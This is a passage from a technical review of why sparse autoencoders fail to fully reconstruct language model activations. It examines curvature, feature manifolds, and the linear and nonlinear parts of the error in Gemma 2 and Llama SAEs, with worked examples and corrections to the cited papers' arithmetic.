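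Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the cloud of points that a layer's activations form, focusing on its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature is how far the cloud departs from a flat surface. They estimate curvature by finding the flat subspace that best fits an activation's 30 nearest neighbours, doing the same for its 200 nearest neighbours, and measuring how much more of the variance lies outside the subspace in the larger group.

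Across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the exponent, and for 87 percent when the researchers predicted each layer from the others. When they held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the exponents better than any curve based on depth alone. This is some evidence that curvature, which changes with depth, was not just a proxy for another property that also changes with depth.

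However, sparse combinations of straight features could also produce the measured curvature, so it does not prove that the features themselves are curved. A larger neighbourhood includes more tokens on which different features are active, which could increase the variance outside the flat subspace.

Six layers, three in each model, had enough widths to fit a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. The three layers in one model would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the layers in both models would do so one time in 36, so Zaher and colleagues rightly call the pattern suggestive. Before fitting, they also discarded widths at which the error rose or improvement sped up. This favours a floor, because the remaining points are more likely to follow a flattening curve.

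They then built 150 artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature independently, and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each shape. Among shapes with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature explained 9 percent. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error left at the largest width, 51 percent compared with 23 percent for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly, as expected, because those shapes have at most 16 dimensions and 32 active latents are enough to cover them.

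The largest of these dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, and Zaher and colleagues do not treat its error as the lowest achievable. They conclude that curvature leaves an error that shrinks only slowly as width increases, and they leave open whether any of it would remain at infinite width.

### When curved features take most of the latents

A curved feature, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call a feature manifold, could also slow scaling by taking latents that would otherwise represent new features. They work out when this would happen in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

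Their model treats training as a decision about how to divide $m$ latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $m_i$ latents, and $L(m_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. Training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = m$$

The sum is valid only if features occupy perpendicular subspaces and each latent responds to a single feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

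If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent captures it and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of $m$ latents therefore gives one to each of the $m$ most common features. If feature frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ ranks features from most to least common, the features without a latent contribute an error proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. The scaling curve is then a power law because the frequencies follow one, and the error approaches zero as $m$ grows.

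A manifold can keep using more latents. On a circle, each latent can cover an arc, and more latents can cover shorter arcs more accurately. Michaud and colleagues represent this gradual improvement as $L(m_i) = m_i^{-\beta}$. One more latent for feature $i$ then reduces the total loss by about $\beta\,p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation this gain is equal for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. It follows that

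$$m_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta > \alpha$, returns from covering a manifold more finely diminish quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $m$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary is. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $m^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would have latents for only about 126 times as many features.

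A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$ and made all the others simple directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to cover the manifold.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on two unknown exponents. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active, and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, when it must be positive in the model. Even without this conflict, the measurements would be hard to interpret, because latents that cover pieces of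 a manifold would change the frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to estimate $\beta$. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, low enough for manifolds to disrupt scaling. But every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength, and when they let the strength vary, as it probably does in language models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs apparently learned one latent for each end of each axis instead of covering the surface piece by piece. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not disrupt scaling in practice.

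Latents that cover neighbouring pieces of one manifold should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate. In the SAE they examined closely, one latent in every pair was inactive across more than 250 million tokens, so it wasn't helping to cover a manifold. Many of the active latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain. They leave open whether real SAEs use up many of their latents on manifolds.

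Their results also make a flat scaling curve weaker evidence of noise. The hollow spheres gave an exponent of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 for Gaussian vectors, although the two experiments used different losses and SAE designs. A long enough tail of rare features could produce a similarly flat curve. The way language models improve with size suggests an $\alpha$ as low as 0.07, though Michaud and colleagues call this reading highly speculative. Over a 64-fold increase in width, as in the Gemma fit, the error would fall by 15 percent for noise, 19 percent for the spheres, and 25 percent for the rare features. In a fit to only seven widths, any of the three could be mistaken for a constant error floor.

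## The part of the error that a linear map can predict

Scaling curves show only the average size of the error. The error vectors also have directions, and a direction in which an SAE keeps making errors may correspond to something it failed to learn. Engels and colleagues looked for such patterns by testing how well a linear map could predict the error from the activation.

An SAE always returns the same reconstruction for the same activation, so $x$ determines $e$. The open question is how much of $e$ a linear map can predict. If an SAE ignored some directions altogether, its error would be the part of $x$ along those directions, which is a linear function of $x$.

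### Two regressions

One regression predicts the whole error vector. It looks for the matrix $B$ and the offset $c$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx + c - e \rVert^2$$

The prediction $Bx + c$ is the linear error, and the remainder, $e - (Bx + c)$, is the nonlinear error. The other regression predicts a single number for each token, the squared length of the error. It looks for a vector $a$ and a number $a_0$ that minimise

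$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(a^\top x + a_0 - \lVert e \rVert^2\big)^2$$

For both regressions, Engels and colleagues ran the language model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They ran each activation through the SAE and subtracted the reconstruction from it to get $e$. They then fitted the regressions to 150,000 randomly chosen activations and computed $R^2$ on the other 97,000.

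Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the formula for each coordinate of the error has 3,585 coefficients, with about 42 examples per coefficient. That makes serious overfitting unlikely. But the random split puts tokens from the same passages in both the training and test sets, so the scores might be somewhat lower on new texts.

The main tests used Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues also tested SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The results were:

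| What the regression predicts | $R^2$, all SAEs tested | $R^2$, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | In wider SAEs | At higher $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error vector | 0.15 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.72 | Lower | Lower |
| Squared length of the error | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.86 to 0.95 | Lower | Higher |

Engels and colleagues summarise these results as showing that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its norm. Both figures need qualification. The score for the vector is an average over coordinates, which need not equal the share of the total error variance that the map predicts. However, a second measurement is available for one SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors had roughly equal lengths. A least-squares fit makes the two parts uncorrelated, so their mean squared lengths add up to that of the whole error,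 and each must account for about half of the total. "About half" is therefore a fair description of that SAE, but not of every SAE in the table.

A probe (a linear formula that estimates one quantity from an activation) with an $R^2$ of 0.9 accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the error's size across tokens. It doesn't reconstruct any of the error, because it predicts the error vector's length but not its direction.

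The vector score falls with width because wider SAEs have less linear error but roughly the same amount of nonlinear error.

### Missing features and unused directions

The simplest way to get a perfectly linear error is for the SAE to miss a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. In the worked example with the activation $(6, 3, 2)$, the SAE had no latent for the third feature, and the error was $(0, 0, 2)$. A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero predicts the error exactly for every combination of feature strengths, so the $R^2$ is 1. An SAE could miss a hundred features and still have an $R^2$ of 1, as long as the missing features were perpendicular to the learned ones.

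Engels and colleagues propose that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not learned, and that these features lie in directions the learned ones barely use. Wider dictionaries miss fewer features, so a linear map can predict a smaller share of their error.

However, a high $R^2$ is evidence that the SAE leaves certain directions unused, but it doesn't show whether they contain sparse features, a dense component or a curved shape. If the third coordinate held random noise, the same matrix would predict the error just as well. If two unused coordinates held a circular feature, a matrix that kept both would reproduce every point on the circle. Engels and colleagues accordingly suggest that the linear error is mostly a mixture of missing features and the dense component.

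There is another way to read the regression. Since $e = x - \hat{x}$, and $x$ is trivially a linear function of itself, predicting $e$ from $x$ is equivalent to predicting $\hat{x}$ from $x$. If $L(x)$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction, then the best prediction of the error is $x - L(x)$, and what remains is

$$e - \big(x - L(x)\big) = L(x) - \hat{x}$$

So the nonlinear error measures how far the SAE's output is from a linear function of its input. Some nonlinear error is inevitable, because different latents are active on different tokens. A method that projected every activation onto the same few directions would have no nonlinear error, even if it reconstructed the activations badly.

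If missing features cause the linear error, an SAE that learns more of the features in a given kind of text should leave less linear error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) made such a comparison in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, some 50 million tokens, and repeated both regressions. The widths ran from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, as in Gemma Scope. Their SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope's. A linear map predicted less of the error vector, and the length of the error was also less predictable.

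O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs had learned medical features that Gemma Scope's general-purpose dictionaries lacked. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but there is another possible explanation. Activations from one kind of text may vary in fewer directions than activations from all kinds, so an SAE trained on that text could cover those directions better, whether the directions contain sparse features or something denser.

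### When features overlap

Superposition spoils the perpendicular case. With more features than dimensions, a missing feature has to share its directions with learned ones, and a linear map can't fully separate them. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Take a two-dimensional space with three features:

$$y_1 = (1, 0), \qquad y_2 = (0, 1), \qquad y_3 = \frac{y_1 + y_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

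Their strengths $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are independent and have the same variance, $s^2$. Suppose that the SAE somehow recovers $w_1$ and $w_2$ exactly and misses only the third feature. Its error is then

$$e = w_3\,y_3$$

which is as simple as an error could be: one missing feature, with one direction. To predict it, the regression has to estimate $w_3$ from $x$. The obvious quantity to use is the length of $x$ along $y_3$:

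$$u = y_3^\top x = w_3 + \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The other two features also contribute to $u$. The perpendicular reading, $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, is of no help, because it is uncorrelated with both $w_3$ and $u$. The best linear prediction therefore uses $u$ alone. The variance of $u$ is $2s^2$, half from the third feature and half from the other two, and its covariance with $w_3$ is $s^2$. The best coefficient is $s^2/2s^2 = 1/2$, and

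$$R^2 = \frac{(s^2)^2}{2s^2 \cdot s^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Half of the variance of a perfectly linear missing feature thus counts as nonlinear error. Apart from a constant, that half is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(w_3 - \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) y_3$$

and it contains nothing but ordinary features with ordinary strengths. The word "nonlinear" describes the failure of the prediction, not the content of the vector.

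A linear map predicts less of the error when the missing feature is weaker. If the variance of $w_3$ is a tenth of that of the other two, $R^2$ drops to $0.1/1.1$, or about 9 percent. Rare features have low variance, so a missing feature that is rare and overlaps with common ones would appear almost entirely in the nonlinear error.

In the example with equal variances, the best linear predictions of $w_1$ and $w_2$ each have an $R^2$ of 3/4. With the 1/2 for $w_3$, the three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The scores add up to the number of dimensions for any set of uncorrelated features that together make up $x$, provided that $x$ varies in every direction. If a model had ten times as many such features as dimensions, a linear map would recover on average a tenth of each feature's variance.

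Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features that share a single dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers both almost completely when the features are rare enough. A low $R^2$ in the regressions can therefore occur even if each missing feature has a single direction.

### Hidden latents and random directions

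How badly overlap distorts the test in practice depends on how a real model arranges its features, which nobody knows. Engels and colleagues studied the problem using artificial activations whose features they knew. They treated the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope SAE, which are sparse sums of its latents' directions, as new activations. They then masked some latents to simulate an SAE that had not learned those features.

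The test worked as they had hoped on these vectors. When they masked more latents, the linear map accounted for the additional error, and the share of variance that neither the simulated SAE nor the linear map explained stayed flat. The directions of SAE latents overlap, but evidently not enough to interfere much with the regression.

The test failed on a different set of artificial activations. Engels and colleagues generated 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space and built each activation from about 100 of them, using some directions much more often than others. They again masked part of the sum. Even without added noise, the unexplained share rose and then fell as they masked more directions. They suggest that random directions lack some structure that SAE latents have.

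Overlap alone would produce this curve. Suppose that the missing features are uncorrelated with the learned ones and supply the same fraction $f$ of the variance in every direction, as would be roughly true of a large number of random directions. No direction is then more typical of the missing features than any other. Measured from the mean, the best linear prediction of the error is simply $f x$, its $R^2$ is $f$, and the share of activation variance left unexplained is

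$$f(1 - f)$$

This is zero when nothing is missing, rises to 1/4 when half the variance is missing, and returns to zero when everything is missing.

By this calculation, the $R^2$ for the error vector would equal the SAE's FVU if the features that Gemma Scope misses were mixed evenly with those it captures. For the SAE with 16,384 latents and an $L_0$ near 60, that would be about 0.31, but the linear map accounts for about half of the error. The missing part must therefore be concentrated to some extent in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

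We can't tell from the baseline which of the two artificial cases is closer to a real model. SAE latents are a convenient stand-in for features, but the directions an SAE has learned may be easier to separate than the ones it has missed.

### Is the linear error just shrinkage?

A linear map could also predict the error if the SAE merely underestimated feature strengths. Suppose an SAE found all the right features but returned every strength 10 percent too low. Its reconstruction would be $\hat{x} = 0.9x$ and its error $e = 0.1x$. A linear map would predict this error with an $R^2$ of 1, even though no feature was missing. Early ReLU SAEs did shrink strengths in this way. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs should be less prone to it, but Engels and colleagues found that these SAEs' reconstructions were still about 10 percent shorter than the activations.

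Their reply rests on direction. If the linear map only corrected for uniform shrinkage, its prediction would point the same way as $x$, and the cosine of the angle between the two would be close to 1. The actual cosine was around 0.5. Since the squared cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along another, only about a quarter of the linear error lies along $x$. (Evenly mixed missing features would also give a cosine of 1, so the same measurement counts against them.)

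Omitted features could account for the missing 10 percent of length without any shrinkage. In the worked example, the SAE returned $(6, 3, 0)$ for $(6, 3, 2)$. The strengths 6 and 3 are exactly right, but the reconstruction is about 4 percent shorter than the activation because it lacks the third feature. Leaving out perpendicular features that hold 19 percent of the squared length would make a reconstruction 10 percent shorter, since $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. The error in the example also has a cosine of about 0.29 with $x$, because the part missing from a vector usually points partly along it.

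The cosine is a weaker control when shrinkage is uneven. Suppose an SAE always returns 90 percent of an activation's first strength and 50 percent of its second. For the activation $x = (6, 3)$, the error is $(0.6, 1.5)$. This error is an exact linear function of $x$ and is entirely shrinkage, but its cosine with $x$ is only 0.75. More latents with more varied shrinkage could lower the cosine further.

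O'Neill and colleagues report a measurement that handles this case better. They define the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, as the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the activations. Solving for it gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}^\top x]}$$

$\gamma$ is 0.9 for an SAE that returns $0.9x$, about 0.85 for the unevenly shrunken example, and exactly 1 for the SAE that returns $(6, 3, 0)$, because its only fault is a missing feature. O'Neill and colleagues found values close to 1 for all the SAEs they examined, including Gemma Scope's. Together with the cosine, this makes shrinkage an unlikely explanation for most of the linear error, although SAEs that understate some strengths and overstate others could still have a $\gamma$ near 1.

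### Why a linear probe can predict the size of the error

It is less obvious why a linear formula should predict the squared length of the error, since doubling a vector quadruples its squared length but only doubles the output of a linear probe without an offset. Engels and colleagues show that the probe's output can still match the squared length when features are sparse.

Start with any vector that is a sum of perpendicular features of unit length, $v = \sum_i w_i y_i$. The cross terms vanish, so its squared length is $\sum_i w_i^2$. A probe built from the same directions, $a = \sum_i b_i y_i$, returns

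$$a^\top v = \sum_i b_i w_i$$

The probe needs $b_i w_i$ to be close to $w_i^2$ for each feature. Requiring the two to agree on average gives $b_i\,\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \mathbb{E}[w_i^2]$, and so

$$b_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[w_i]}$$

If the error consists of features the autoencoder didn't learn, the same probe works with the sum taken over only those features. It can recover their strengths from $x$ as long as they are perpendicular to the learned features.

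How well this works depends on how much a feature's strength varies. In the easiest case, a scaled Bernoulli distribution, feature $i$ has a fixed strength $s_i$ with probability $p_i$ and is otherwise off. Then $\mathbb{E}[w_i^2] = p_i s_i^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[w_i] = p_i s_i$, so $b_i = s_i$. The prediction is exact because $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$ whether the feature is on or off. For example, if the strengths are 6, 3 and 2, the probe is $(6, 3, 2)$. When only the first and third features are active, the vector is $(6, 0, 2)$, with a squared length of 40, and the probe returns 36 + 4 = 40.

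Engels and colleagues also consider strengths that follow a Poisson distribution, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, with mean $\lambda_i$. Here $\mathbb{E}[w_i^2] = \lambda_i^2 + \lambda_i$, so $b_i = \lambda_i + 1$. For independent features, the correlation between the probe's output and the true squared length is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i(\lambda_i + 1)(2\lambda_i + 1)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i(4\lambda_i^2 + 6\lambda_i + 1)}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i(\lambda_i + 1)^2}}$$

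When every $\lambda_i$ is 1, the sums are proportional to 6, 11 and 4, and the correlation is $6/\sqrt{44}$, or about 0.90. Engels and colleagues make an arithmetic error and give it as $6/\sqrt{66}$, or 0.73. This matters for the argument because a correlation of 0.73 would mean an $R^2$ of only about 0.5, well below what they measured on real errors. The correct correlation gives an $R^2$ of 0.82.

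Matching averages does not generally give the least-squares weights. A regression with an offset would choose $2\lambda_i + 1$ for the Poisson case. If all features have the same $\lambda$, the correlation is unaffected, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change it. The formula for $R^2$ then simplifies to

$$R^2 = \frac{(2\lambda + 1)^2}{4\lambda^2 + 6\lambda + 1}$$

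which never falls below 0.8, its value at $\lambda = 0.5$. More variable strengths lower the score further. For rare features whose strengths follow an exponential distribution when they are active, it is about 0.75. The measured range of 0.70 to 0.95 is thus roughly what one would expect if the errors were sums of sparse, nearly perpendicular features with moderately variable strengths.

Real features are not exactly perpendicular, and each overlapping pair that is active together adds a cross term, $2 w_i w_j\, y_i^\top y_j$, to the squared length. To check that the argument still holds, Engels and colleagues took reconstructions from an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 62, and fitted a probe with no constant offset to predict each reconstruction's squared length from the reconstruction itself. The probe's value along each latent's direction was approximately equal to that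 latent's average activation, as the theory predicts when strengths don't vary much.

### Simpler predictors

Engels and colleagues also tested whether something simpler than the full activation could predict the size of the error, since some tokens may just be hard and long activations may have long errors. On Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 60 at each layer, they tried four predictors: the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation, and the language model's loss on the token. All four did considerably worse than the full activation at most layers, especially the later ones. In the first few layers, token identity did better than the activation, which they connect to earlier evidence that the first layers of a language model mostly process each token separately.

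A probe with access to all 3,584 coordinates should predict the size of the error better than the number of active latents, the activation's length or the loss, each of which is a single number. Token identity is a fairer comparison because it allows a separate prediction for each word or piece of a word. It fails at later layers, which means that the size of the error depends on context as well as on the token.

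The error could be predictable in this way without being made of missing features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs computer code badly, for whatever reason, and the model represents "this text is code" along one direction. A probe could use that direction to predict large errors for code without any information about what those errors contain. The four simpler predictors would not rule this out, because none of them captures the topic of a passage.

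The effect of $L_0$ is also hard to reconcile with the missing-feature account. Wider SAEs score lower on both regressions, which Engels and colleagues attribute to missing features making up a smaller share of the error. Raising $L_0$ also makes the error vector less predictable. If the reason were the same, the length of the error should become less predictable too, but it becomes more predictable.

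## The part of the error that a linear map cannot predict

For the SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, half of the error remains after the best linear prediction. To compare this remainder across SAEs, Engels and colleagues add the linear prediction to the reconstruction and measure how much of the activation is still missing:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - (\hat{x} + Bx + c) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

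The numerator is the mean squared length of the nonlinear error, so the score is the nonlinear error as a share of the activations' variance. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear map predicts half of the variance of its error. Its $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is then 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. A wider SAE might have an FVU of 0.20, with a linear map predicting only a quarter of the variance of its error. Its score would also be 0.15, since 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The wider SAE has less total error, but only the linearly predictable part is smaller.

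### What happens as dictionaries grow

Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed $L_0$, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ stayed about the same as width increased. The pattern also held for individual tokens in a sample of 100, where the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same length. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error.

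At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, however, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ fell somewhat as SAE width increased. This decline is uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at those layers, but it is a reason not to assume that nonlinear error stays constant in general.

For layer 20, one can combine the constant with the fitted scaling curve, whose floor is 0.186. Half of the narrowest SAE's FVU of 0.311 is about 0.155. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, the total divides as follows:

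| Width | Total FVU | Part above the floor | Linear error below the floor | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.155 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.155 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error above the floor to features the SAE has not learned, because only that part shrinks as the SAE learns more. As it shrinks, the nonlinear share of the error grows from half to about 70 percent.

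The middle column depends on an extrapolated floor. A pure power law fits the same range almost as well, and it would bring the total error down to 0.155, the level of the nonlinear error, at about 60 million latents. The nonlinear error can't be larger than the total, so beyond that width either the total error would have to stop following the power law or the nonlinear error would have to start falling. If the nonlinear error never shrank, the total error would have a floor, but the evidence that the nonlinear error is constant covers only a 64-fold range of widths.

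### A model with three terms

To explain the two parts of the error, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what a network represents takes the form of sparse linear features. They write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the dense component, which could include nonlinear representations as well as noise. Suppose an SAE has learned the first $m$ features, but with slightly wrong strengths $\hat{w}_i$ and directions $\hat{y}_i$. Its reconstruction is

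$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$$

and subtracting this from $x$ gives

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

The introduced error is the true contribution of the learned features minus the SAE's version of it. Engels and colleagues mistakenly reverse this subtraction. In the earlier example with an activation of $(7.2, 3, 1.6)$, the absent feature contributed $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$ and the introduced error was $(-1.2, 0, 0)$, which add up to the actual error of $(0, 0, 1.6)$. If the sign of the introduced error were reversed, the sum would be $(2.4, 0, 1.6)$.

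The equation itself is only bookkeeping. Using it to interpret the regression takes several assumptions:

- The SAE gives one latent to each of the $m$ most common features and cannot learn any of the dense component.
- The absent features and the dense component lie in directions perpendicular to all the learned features.
- No part of the introduced error is a linear function of $x$.

If all of these hold, a linear map can recover the absent features and the dense component from the perpendicular directions, and the error it fails to predict is exactly the introduced error. The linear error that would remain in an infinitely wide SAE is then the dense component, which is about 3 percent of the variance in the table above.

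The perpendicularity assumption cannot be exactly true if the learned features span the whole space, as 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions normally would. At best, the learned features vary very little in some directions. Where the directions overlap, the linear map fails to predict part of the absent features and the dense component, as in the example where it lost half the variance of one missing feature. Engels and colleagues therefore describe the nonlinear error in that case as an upper bound on the introduced error.

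### Can introduced error be linear?

The upper bound holds only if introduced error can't be linear in $x$, and the interpretation depends most on this assumption. Engels and colleagues call it reasonable because the SAE is a nonlinear function of $x$. They are right about errors caused by thresholds. If a latent has a threshold of 1, the SAE omits a feature with strength 0.9 entirely but reconstructs one with strength 1.1 in full. The error rises with the feature's strength up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no linear function can match.

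Competition for a limited number of active latents has a similar effect. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs only the stronger of two features, even if it has latents for both. In the three-term model, the missing weaker feature counts as introduced error, and the direction of this error depends on which feature is stronger. This fits the finding that $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ falls when more latents can be active.

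But some introduced error is linear. In the example with the activation $(7.2, 3, 1.6)$, the SAE overstated the first feature because the missing third feature overlapped with it. The introduced error there is −0.75 times the third coordinate of $x$, whatever the strengths of the features. A linear map would predict it exactly, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ would be zero.

Features that form a hierarchy can produce linear introduced error without any overlap. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical study of which features an optimal dictionary can leave out, considers a "labrador" feature that is active only when "dog" is. An optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador" must tilt the dog latent towards the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. Suppose dog points along $(1, 0)$ and labrador along $(0, 1)$,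 both have strength 1 when active, and a quarter of dogs are labradors. The best single direction is proportional to $(1, 0.25)$. The SAE then adds 0.25 times the labrador direction to the reconstruction of every dog, so the introduced error along that direction is −0.25 times the first coordinate of $x$.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if some introduced error is linear, their method will underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component. Overlap makes the method overestimate the introduced error. When both effects are present, the nonlinear error is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the introduced error.

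### Adding known noise

Nobody can check the decomposition on a real activation, because the true features are unknown. Engels and colleagues checked it on the artificial activations described earlier, which they passed back through the SAE with some latents masked. To simulate a dense component, they added Gaussian noise to the artificial activation. To simulate introduced error, they added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output. They then estimated both quantities as they would for a real SAE and compared the estimates with the amounts of noise they had added:

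| Where they added noise | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SAE output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate mostly tracks the right kind of noise, but the 0.14 suggests some leakage. Engels and colleagues accept that part of the real nonlinear error may come from the dense component.

However, the simulation can't test whether introduced error is linear. The random noise it adds to the output is unrelated to the activation, so no linear map could predict it. Real introduced error is a fixed function of the activation and, as the dog example shows, can be linear. The high correlations therefore show that the method works when no linear map can predict the introduced error, which is the method's most doubtful assumption.

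The same method failed on sums of random directions, where an even mixture of missing and learned features can by itself leave up to a quarter of the variance unexplained. A measured $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ of 0.155 is well within that range, so its size alone is not evidence of introduced error. Engels and colleagues argue that random directions are a poor model of language model activations, citing work on how models respond to perturbations.

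### Do the two parts behave differently?

If the linear error contains absent features and the nonlinear error doesn't, the two should differ. Engels and colleagues compared them in three ways and found differences in two. In the other comparison, both parts worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

One of these tests measured how well a linear probe on $x$ could predict the squared length of each part. Such a probe works well when the vector whose squared length it predicts is a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. Across 329 SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, the probe predicted the squared length of the activation almost perfectly, but it was notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of linear features from $x$.

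The comparison favours the linear error from the start. That part is $Bx + c$, so it is a weighted sum with exactly the same feature strengths as $x$. If the squared length of $x$ is predictable because its features are sparse, the linear error should inherit much of that predictability. Vectors with a large constant part also do well on this test regardless of what else they contain. If $x = \bar{x} + \delta$, then

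$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 + 2\,\bar{x}^\top \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

and the middle term, which is linear, dominates the variation when $\bar{x}$ is long. The regression forces the nonlinear error to average zero on the data used to fit it, so it gets no such help.

Ordinary linear features can also fail the test if they overlap. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, the nonlinear error was half of $w_3 - (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ along a single direction, apart from a constant. Ignoring the constant, its squared length is 0.25 when only the third feature is active with strength 1, and 0.125 when only the first is. When both are active, their contributions nearly cancel and the squared length is about 0.02. A linear probe would predict a longer error for two active features than for one. We should therefore expect a low score from introduced error,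 but also from features that a linear map could not separate.

The other involved training a new SAE on each part of the error. Engels and colleagues chose the SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, and trained each new SAE for about 100 million tokens. The one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error. They also compared the interpretability of 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each new SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each latent based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other text. Latents from the SAE trained on the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher, whether the examples activated them strongly or weakly.

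These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. Both new SAEs left more than half of their target unexplained, compared with only about 31 percent of the activations for the original SAE. If the linear error were mostly ordinary sparse features, one might expect an SAE to learn it much better. The features may be too rare, or much of the linear error may be dense. The comparison also uses only one SAE at one layer.

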